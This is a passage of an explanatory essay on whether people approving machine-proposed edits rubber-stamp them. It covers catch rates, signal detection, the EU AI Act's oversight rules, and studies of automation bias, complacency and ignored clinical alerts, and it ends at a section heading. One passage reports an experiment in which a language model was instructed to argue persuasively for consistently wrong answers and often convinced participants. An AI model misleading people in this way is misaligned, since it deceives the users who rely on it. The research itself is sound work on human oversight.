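# Whether human approval of machine-proposed knowledge edits degrades into rubber-stamping

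## When does approval count as rubber-stamping, and how can it be measured?

A proposal is a change to a record that software drafts and that takes effect only if a person approves it. Encyclopedias, databases, program code, company rules and the notes that AI assistants keep about their users now receive changes this way. The person is there to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation researchers have long worried that a person who sees mostly correct proposals will stop checking them and simply click "approve". This is usually called rubber-stamping, meaning approval that depends little or not at all on whether the proposal is right.

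Suppose a small museum keeps a database of painters. A language model reads a batch of old obituaries and suggests changing one painter's year of birth from 1847 to 1874. A volunteer sees both values, a link to the obituary, and buttons to approve or reject the change. She can click a button in a second or two, but opening the obituary, finding the date and considering whether the model or the newspaper swapped two digits would take perhaps three minutes. The museum's log records only her name and her click, whether or not she checked the obituary.

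### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

The approval rate, the share of all proposals that a reviewer approves, is the easiest number to get from such a log. But the museum wants to know the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects or corrects. It also wants to know the false rejection rate, the share of good proposals that a reviewer rejects, since throwing away good work does harm too. All three rates depend on, or interact with, the error prevalence, which is the share of proposals that are wrong before review.

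Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewer A reads the sources and rejects 60 proposals, of which 40 are wrong and 20 are good. Reviewer B reads nothing and rejects 60 at random. Because 5% of the proposals are wrong, about 3 of B's rejections will be correct by chance.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught, of 50 | 40 | about 3 |
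| Good proposals rejected, of 950 | 20 | about 57 |
| Approval rate | 94% | 94% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 6% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 6% |
| Wrong proposals among the 940 approved | 10 (1%) | about 47 (5%) |

B's approved set is as bad as the queue B started with. The review took time and discarded 57 good changes without improving anything, yet the two approval rates are identical, so an approval rate alone can't measure scrutiny.

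A little algebra makes the reason plain. Write p for the error prevalence, c for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f].

This is one equation with three unknowns, and even a museum that knew p would still have two. If 5% of proposals are wrong, a 94% approval rate could come from a reviewer who catches every error and rejects about 1% of the good proposals, or from one who catches no errors and rejects about 6% of the good ones. Knowing p does put an upper limit on the share of errors caught. With the same 5% error rate, a reviewer who approves 98% of proposals rejects 20 in every 1,000 and so catches at most 20 of the 50 errors.

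Changes in the approval rate over time mislead in a similar way. Suppose the museum switches to a better model, and now only 5 proposals in 1,000 are wrong. Reviewer A reviews exactly as before, catching 4 of the 5 and rejecting about 21 good proposals. A's approval rate rises from 94% to 97.5%. A manager watching that figure might conclude that A has grown careless, even though only the model has changed.

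### Telling rubber-stamping from calibrated trust

A more exact test for rubber-stamping may be whether a reviewer's catch rate equals their false rejection rate. B meets this test, rejecting 6% of wrong proposals and 6% of good ones. So does someone who approves everything, since both rates are zero. The further the catch rate rises above the false rejection rate, the more the reviewer's decisions depend on what is in the proposal.

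But a low catch rate is not always a fault. With calibrated trust, reviewers check less in proportion to how reliable the proposer has proved. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), which concerns tools that monitor AI systems for unfair outputs, uses a similar idea called warranted trust. This includes users' ability to judge adequately when to rely on a system's outputs and when to reject them.

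A hypothetical Reviewer C opens the source for one proposal in five, picked at random, checks it with A's skill, and approves the other four without opening theirs. C's catch rate is 16%. In the original queue, with 50 errors per 1,000 proposals, C misses 42, which is poor work for most purposes. If the model makes only one error per 1,000, the same behavior lets through about one, and the hours needed to do better would be hard to justify unless that error were very harmful. The catch rate therefore has to be read together with how common errors are, how much harm a typical error does and how much effort a check takes.

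In practice, the "in proportion" part of the definition distinguishes the two kinds of high approval rate. A reviewer with calibrated trust checks more when the proposals get worse, or when they concern a subject the model is known to handle poorly. A reviewer who stopped opening sources in January because the model was excellent, and who would not notice if an update broke it in March, is no longer calibrated, even if the model still works well. The evidence that justifies checking less comes from checking, so a reviewer who stops altogether also stops learning whether the trust is still deserved.

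### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, treats a person's ability to tell good from bad separately from their general willingness to say yes. In this model, every proposal raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong proposals raise more on average, but good and wrong proposals overlap because some good changes look odd and some errors look natural. The reviewer rejects any proposal that raises more suspicion than a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good proposals. Moving the threshold doesn't change the overlap, and the reviewer needs better evidence, more time or more knowledge to reduce it.

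The usual measure of ability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. For Reviewer A this gives 0.84 − (−2.03), or about 2.9. For Reviewer B it gives exactly zero. If A became more suspicious without becoming any more able, and so caught 95% of errors instead of 80%, the formula implies that A would reject about 104 good proposals instead of 20. (This assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and wrong proposals, which is a convenience and probably false in detail.)

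The theory also suggests that even a sensible reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Rejections are then more likely to be mistakes, so the best threshold moves towards approval, while d′ stays the same. But one can't reliably distinguish rubber-stamping from calibrated trust by whether d′ falls, because reviewers also save effort by not looking, and d′ depends on both a reviewer's skill and how often they use it. Reviewer C, who has A's skill but uses it on only a fifth of the queue, scores about 1.6. A d′ near zero is strong evidence of rubber-stamping if the proposals deserved checking, but intermediate values need interpretation.

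*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies signal detection to people who monitor AI systems, and one of its preconditions for success is that they can detect the relevant cues. Poor interfaces, too little viewing time, or a lack of attention, motivation or training can prevent this. If the museum's screen showed only "1847" and "1874", with no link to the obituary, even an attentive volunteer would have almost no way to tell a good change from a bad one, and her d′ would be near zero. Her approvals would still count as rubber-stamping under the definition used here, though the fault would lie with whoever designed the screen.

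### Why the usual stand-ins mislead

To compute a catch rate, someone has to establish independently which proposals were wrong. A second expert can re-check a random sample of both approved and rejected proposals, but this is expensive, and the estimate is imprecise when errors are rare. Catching 40 of 50 errors gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%, while catching 4 of 5 gives roughly 38% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use. Planted errors, which are known-wrong proposals that an organisation slips into the queue to test the reviewer, are attractive mainly because they avoid these problems. Most organisations use neither method and rely on data their software already records.

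Review time is the most common measure. If a reviewer approves a proposal in two seconds and its source takes a minute to read, that is good evidence that the reviewer did not read the source in that time. A short review is much weaker evidence of carelessness when the reviewer may not need the source. An expert on a painter may know the painter's birth year by heart, and a spelling correction needs only a glance. Long review times can also mislead, because a browser tab left open over lunch can be recorded as an hour of review. Average times are particularly hard to interpret when the mix of proposals is changing. If a model starts proposing more small corrections, the average will fall even if reviewers are just as careful as before.

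Comments seem to be a better measure, since writing one takes some thought, but people comment on what is easy to comment on. A reviewer can leave a dozen remarks about wording and miss a wrong date in the same sentence. A good proposal may deserve no comment, so we can infer little from a lack of comments. Once a manager starts counting comments, reviewers will presumably write more of them to raise the count.

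Later reverts, where another editor undoes an approved change, are useful because they come from someone other than the reviewer. But they count only the errors that someone notices, so they can rank two reviewers in the wrong order. Suppose reviewer A approves 10 errors in edits about famous painters, where later readers find 90% of such errors, and reviewer B approves 47 in edits about obscure painters, where they find 10%. Editors then revert 9 of A's errors and about 5 of B's, which makes B look like the better reviewer. Editors also revert changes because of taste or a quarrel, and a revert count leaves out the errors that the reviewer stopped, which are needed to calculate a catch rate.

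Very short review times or a cluster of reverts in the records can still show which approvals to investigate, but the records cannot replace a sample of proposals that somebody has checked for correctness.

### Why the approval step carries weight

The difference between A and B matters partly because human approval can change how the law classifies a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person can take a decision outside the restriction. Some official guidance addresses this loophole by treating too-frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect still automated. But this test relies on the approval rate, so a reviewer could pass it by rejecting proposals at random, as B does.

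The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or in medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A model that corrects dates for a museum would ordinarily fall outside this class. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

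Article 14 neither sets a catch rate nor requires anyone to measure one. An overseer can be aware that people over-rely on machines and still do it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. It also finds that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that uses the system controls much of that context, including how many cases a reviewer gets and how long they have for each.

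These duties are not yet in force. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

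*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; journal version 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green argues that people are mostly bad at the oversight these policies assign to them. They follow wrong advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. He also argues that the requirement helps agencies adopt tools with known faults. When critics object, an agency can answer that a person will make the final decision, which weakens the objection without fixing the faults. The vendor and the agency can then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead have agencies justify the use of an algorithm in advance, with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit that justification to public review and approval.

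*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a tool's recommendation when its risk score was wrong. The workers decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse warrants an investigation, and since August 2016 the tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the tool wrong inputs, many of them false zeros from database queries, which made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers could use these errors much as they would have used deliberately planted ones. They recomputed what each score should have been and compared the workers' decisions. The workers had changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. They were less likely to follow the recommendation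 when the score was wrong even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

This answers Green only in part. It refutes any claim that people in such roles can only rubber-stamp. Still, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the "right" score was what the tool would have produced with correct inputs, which is not the same as the child's actual risk. The workers had also heard the call and could consult the family's records themselves, so they had grounds for suspicion that did not come from the tool. The museum volunteer may lack such grounds.

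That fits the account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues regard the evidence on oversight as mixed and propose four conditions for it to work. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to keep attention on the task and act on a decision, and want to reduce the risk. The museum could fail on any of these if nobody acts on rejections, the screen shows no sources, the queue is too dull for a normal person to stay alert, or the volunteer mainly wants to clear the backlog.

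Green's argument about legitimacy still seems to hold, because it concerns organisations that claim credit for oversight without showing that it works. Allegheny County disclosed its glitch and let outsiders study the decisions made under it. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as uncommon. An organisation that requires approval but records only the clicks cannot tell whether it employs A or B.

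## Why do people approve machine suggestions that are wrong?

Most reviewers who let errors through have looked at something, unlike B, who read nothing. Psychologists have spent decades studying why people who look still miss errors. Much of their work concerns pilots, radiologists and students answering puzzles, and only a little involves people approving edits, so how far a result applies to a queue of proposals is often a matter of judgement.

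### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

The automation bias that the AI Act warns of takes two forms: following a machine's wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 undergraduates on a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid and half without. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results. In eight trials of about eight minutes each, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges for readings in a red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The aid monitored the system, announced these events and told the students what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges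 and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same 6. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they didn't think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

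Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They gave roughly 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and roughly 6 fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way whatever the aid's reliability, which is doubtful, the aid would stop being useful once it mishandled about 20% of events. So people may be right to use such an aid and still be a poor safeguard against its errors. These students caught only about a third of the wrong instructions, even though the right answer was on the same screen.

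In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of 6 wrong instructions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference (3.31), and neither did adding a co-pilot or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who were taught about automation bias followed only 2.59, but missed as many unannounced events as the others. This gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of the bias, though the informed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The co-pilot result is weak evidence about the Act's rule that two people separately confirm a biometric match, because the pilot and co-pilot worked together and only the pilot pressed the buttons.

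Professionals might do better, since they can use their own skills to judge the machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong.

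| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study. Experience clearly helped, especially when the AI suggested too serious a category, but even this group correctly categorised fewer than half of the cases the AI had labelled wrongly.

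These falls probably overstate the harm that wrong advice did. The experiment compared readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, and included none made without suggestions, so the gap between the columns also includes how much the right suggestions helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the readers were responding to a simulated system. Radiologists would presumably stop trusting a real product fairly quickly if it misjudged 12 mammograms in 40.

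In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readings, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers, but they were evidently much harder to mislead than the inexperienced ones.

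Percentages from such studies are hard to compare because researchers count the bias in different ways. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate would be higher among the cases where the advice could do harm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, may instead overstate the bias, because it counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, including mistakes that a resident might have made alone.

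### Language models that argue and cite

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the museum volunteer's situation. In it, 2,784 online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

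The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. In another table the AI's figure was right, but workers had to know an accounting distinction to see why, and only 21% of answers were correct. A worker who deferred to the AI would have been right. Lack of knowledge therefore seems to explain more of the poor results here than trust in machines does, although workers with favourable attitudes to AI did approve more of the wrong figures.

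Some expected influences had little or no effect in the same experiment. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong did not change how people handled the next seven. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers didn't help. When workers had to type in a correct value after rejecting a figure, they rejected slightly fewer figures, both right and wrong ones, and overall accuracy barely changed.

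A language model can also give reasons and sources, which ought to make its errors easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians. Each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them.

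But when physicians thought that a source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive-looking sources at random, so these questions may have been harder. Still, the result casts doubt on telling reviewers to check the source as a remedy, because these physicians did look at the sources. The museum volunteer could likewise open the obituary, find "1874" in it, and approve the change without noticing that 1874 was the year the painter's family moved house.

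Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn to discount bad advice. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

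That result partly reflects how hard the questions were. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing between two options, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge the model's arguments. A reviewer who knows the subject should do better. But the lack of feedback is realistic. After the museum volunteer clicks "approve", nobody tells her the painter's true birth year, and she may never hear about the errors she let in.

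Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, most people consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Because the study included a group without AI, it is a better guide to the harm done by wrong advice than the mammography figures. Comparing only right advice with wrong advice would have shown a 40-point gap, even though wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 15 points.

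Not every study finds people so easily led. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants moved towards a language model's guess less strongly when the guess was wrong, so they had at least some sense of which answers to doubt. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary clinical practice, looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. Statistical classifiers could not tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence against copying, which seems too strong. If the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, copied and independent notes would look much the same, and a few copied errors would hardly show up in a comparison of all the notes. (People can also give AI too little weight, as they did in a 2026 fact-checking experiment.)

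Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because they use different participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine that did used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the task and often wanted to finish quickly. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review properly could account for much of the bias. But physicians can be misled too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately flawed ChatGPT suggestions still did significantly worse than those given sound ones.

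### Complacency and divided attention

A reviewer can also miss errors by attending to something else, without being persuaded of anything. Researchers call this complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically while busy with other tasks. The classic demonstration is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993).

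In one experiment, volunteers completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system detected and fixed engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when it failed. For some volunteers, the system handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the variable system caught about 82% of its failures, compared with about 33% for those with the constant one. The difference emerged after roughly 20 minutes. When monitoring the engines was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied.

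Approval queues often resemble the condition in which people become complacent. A language model's reliability may stay much the same for months, and the person reviewing its proposals usually has other work. In Beck and colleagues' study, early errors may have made no difference because the workers had little chance to become complacent. Going by their average times, the whole task took about nine minutes, and they had nothing else to do.

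Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. People have limited attention, and other tasks draw it away from a system that seems reliable. The longer the system runs without a visible failure, the safer it seems to pay less attention. Noticing a failure makes people more attentive again, but people who are barely watching notice fewer failures, so this correction weakens as it becomes more necessary. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

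They also distinguish paying attention from looking. In some of the experiments they reviewed, people opened the display that contradicted the machine's advice and followed the advice anyway. If the same thing happens in a museum, logging whether reviewers opened the source would be better than logging clicks on "approve", but some reviewers who opened it could still have looked without paying attention. The timing data from Beck and colleagues also support this distinction, because workers spent about 55 seconds on each figure whether or not it was right, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

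Inattention explains the flight experiments better than it explains some of the language-model experiments. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were having a conversation about a single question, so they were very unlikely to have been distracted. They lacked the knowledge to resist being misled and never found out that they had been. Giving such people fewer competing tasks would probably not help much.

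### When errors are rare

A better model leaves fewer errors to find, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. They also tend to miss more the longer they watch. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found that people become less willing to report a signal, less able to distinguish one, and more prone to complete lapses of attention.

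The double step in Mackworth's task lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse in attention was enough to miss it. A proposed edit, however, stays on the screen until the reviewer acts, and a tired volunteer can take a break. The decrement therefore probably matters most where reviewers have a quota or can't choose their own pace.

People seem to miss more errors when errors are rare, even when they control their own pace. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures loosely modelled on airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up looking sooner when tools were rare.

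Later work has confirmed this finding, called the prevalence effect, but also shown its limits. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), participants could take back their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. They had apparently got into the habit of pressing "no" and often noticed the target a moment too late. But *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that the effect came back with more complex pictures. An undo button would therefore be a sensible feature for an approval screen and easy to add, but it would not help reviewers catch errors that take some effort to see.

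Evidence from medicine is mixed as well. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied the share of chest images with an abnormality from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones. That measure would not detect a change only in how readily readers report an abnormality. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added known cancer cases to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set that was half cancers.

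This contrast fits the signal detection theory described earlier. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, concluded that when targets are rare, people raise their threshold for reporting one but can still tell targets from clutter equally well. A sensible reviewer would raise the threshold too, so the prevalence effect alone is not evidence of carelessness, although stopping the search early may be.

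It is less clear how well this describes a person checking a date. The museum volunteer doesn't have to search for the error, because the screen shows her exactly what the proposed change is. But she could approve it without opening the obituary, which is the closest equivalent to ending a search early, and she would probably do so more often if the last 200 changes had been fine. This is a guess by analogy and needs testing on real queues.

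Even if the effect carries over in full, a better model should result in fewer accepted errors from the same number of proposals. Suppose reviewers of 10,000 proposals had the same miss rates as Wolfe's volunteers. They would miss 160 of 1,000 errors (16%) if 10% of proposals were wrong, and 30 of 100 errors (30%) if 1% were wrong. The higher miss rate would cancel only part of the better model's benefit to the museum.

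Researchers need enough errors to count, so their experiments include wrong suggestions far more often than a good model would make them. In the mammography study, 30% of suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in Beck and colleagues' scored tables, four in seven were. Reviewers in a real queue where 1% of suggestions are wrong might catch a smaller share of the errors than these participants did.

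### When not checking is reasonable

A reviewer whose trust matches the model's reliability will still miss some errors, as Reviewer C did when the model rarely erred. Moray and Inagaki (2000) likewise argued in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even someone who monitors at the best possible rate, given everything else they have to do, will miss some faults. Showing that someone was complacent requires evidence that they checked less often than they should have.

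A simple model gives a rough idea of how often that is. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error goes in, and c the cost of checking. (In the earlier formula for the approval rate, c stood for the catch rate.) Then a check is worth making when

p × q × L > c.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and reveals 80% of errors, and each undetected error creates 60 minutes of work later. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 2 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 4%, of suggestions are wrong. If the museum's model is wrong 1% of the time, a check takes 2 minutes and prevents about half a minute of later work on average, so a volunteer who approves without checking saves time overall.

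Whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on how often reviewers catch errors and how much harm those errors do. If reviewers catch only 31% of errors, as they did with the rule-based errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 11% of proposals are wrong. Giving reviewers clearer evidence or training, so that they catch more errors, would often be better than urging them to try harder. If an error causes a loss of 100 hours instead of one, as a wrong drug dose easily might, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.04% of proposals are wrong. Using one average for a mixed queue can therefore make it seem reasonable to skip the proposals that most need checking.

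The model also assumes that the reviewer knows p, but in practice she has to check some proposals to estimate it. Suppose the volunteer checks one proposal in 50 at random and an update raises the machine's error rate from 1% to 10%. Each check now has an 8% chance of finding an error, so her first find takes 12 or 13 checks on average, by which time about 625 proposals have gone through. Learning this way is slow, but without any feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants did not learn to distrust even an adviser that was always wrong.

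Approving without checking can be the right choice for each proposal and still lead to many more errors in total. The table compares the museum's old model, whose proposals a volunteer reviews, with a better model that makes ten times as many proposals, which no one reviews. As before, each check takes 2 minutes and each error that gets in takes up an hour.

| | Old model, reviewed | New model, not reviewed |
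|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong before review | 10% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 0% |
| Errors that get in | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that get in, per 100 proposals | 2 | 1 |
| Time spent checking | 33 hours | none |
| Time lost to errors | 20 hours | 100 hours |

The error rate has halved, but the database has gained five times as many errors. Reviewing all 10,000 proposals would take 333 hours and save 80, so on these assumptions the museum is right not to do it. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how people use the database. The lower error rate helps someone who looks up one painter, but the larger total is worse for anyone who has to clean up the errors or needs a list with no mistakes. If most of the extra 9,000 proposals are trivial, the museum might do better to have the model propose fewer edits.

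Reviewers also have less reason to check when other people bear most of the loss from a mistake. The reviewer spends the 2 minutes checking, but the 60 minutes lost to an error usually fall on readers, other editors or a patient. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of that loss, checking is in their own interest only when more than about 42% of proposals are wrong, although it benefits everyone taken together from about 4%. Between those two rates, a self-interested reviewer will approve without looking, and the organisation will be worse off. Volunteers and professionals do care about other people, so the true gap is presumably smaller. But an organisation widens the gap if it sets a quota for proposals processed and never counts the errors.

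Experiments have the same problem, since the students in Skitka's simulator lost nothing real when they pressed the wrong button. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. People still accepted most of the wrong answers, so a lack of consequences doesn't fully explain why they approve them. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback.

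*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the view that deference is rational. Participants could decline to answer any question, and in the AI condition they could consult a model that was usually wrong on these questions. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI answered 27% correctly and admitted ignorance 44% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 9% and 3%. Paying participants for accuracy raised them only to 16% and 8%. Participants may reasonably have expected the AI to know the answers, since AI usually does. But people who answered on their own did better, and they didn't have to spend time checking the AI's answers.

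## What do clinicians' responses to computer alerts and drafts show?

Hospitals have interrupted doctors with computer warnings for decades, so they have large records of how people respond to prompts in real work, where a mistake can hurt someone. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against a database of drug hazards and the patient's record. If it finds a problem, such as an allergy or an interaction with another drug the patient takes, an alert appears before the order goes through. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by dismissing it and carrying on.

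Overriding an alert is in one sense the opposite of rubber-stamping, because the doctor dismisses a machine's warning instead of accepting its proposal. The doctor also wrote the order, presumably for a reason, while the museum volunteer did not draft the change she approves. Override rates therefore don't measure how readily people defer to machines. But in both jobs most prompts turn out not to matter, and one click lets the work go ahead. A false alarm is like a good proposal, since the right response is to carry on, and an alert that should change the order is like a wrong proposal. This makes the comparison useful for understanding how people respond to a long series of prompts that seldom matter.

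### How often clinicians override alerts

Van der Sijs led the electronic prescribing project at a Rotterdam hospital, where doctors complained to her that the system produced too many useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. Her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), includes a 2006 review, written with colleagues, of 17 publications on drug safety alerts. Clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, with a few exceptions such as serious overdose warnings, which clinicians at one hospital overrode 27% of the time. At another site, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. In a survey of British general practitioners, 22% admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

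Newer studies report similar override rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with rates from 46% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found a rate of 79.8%. Prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode even most of the alerts that the system classed as "very severe" (88.2% of 38,409), according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

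### Why a high override rate can be mostly correct

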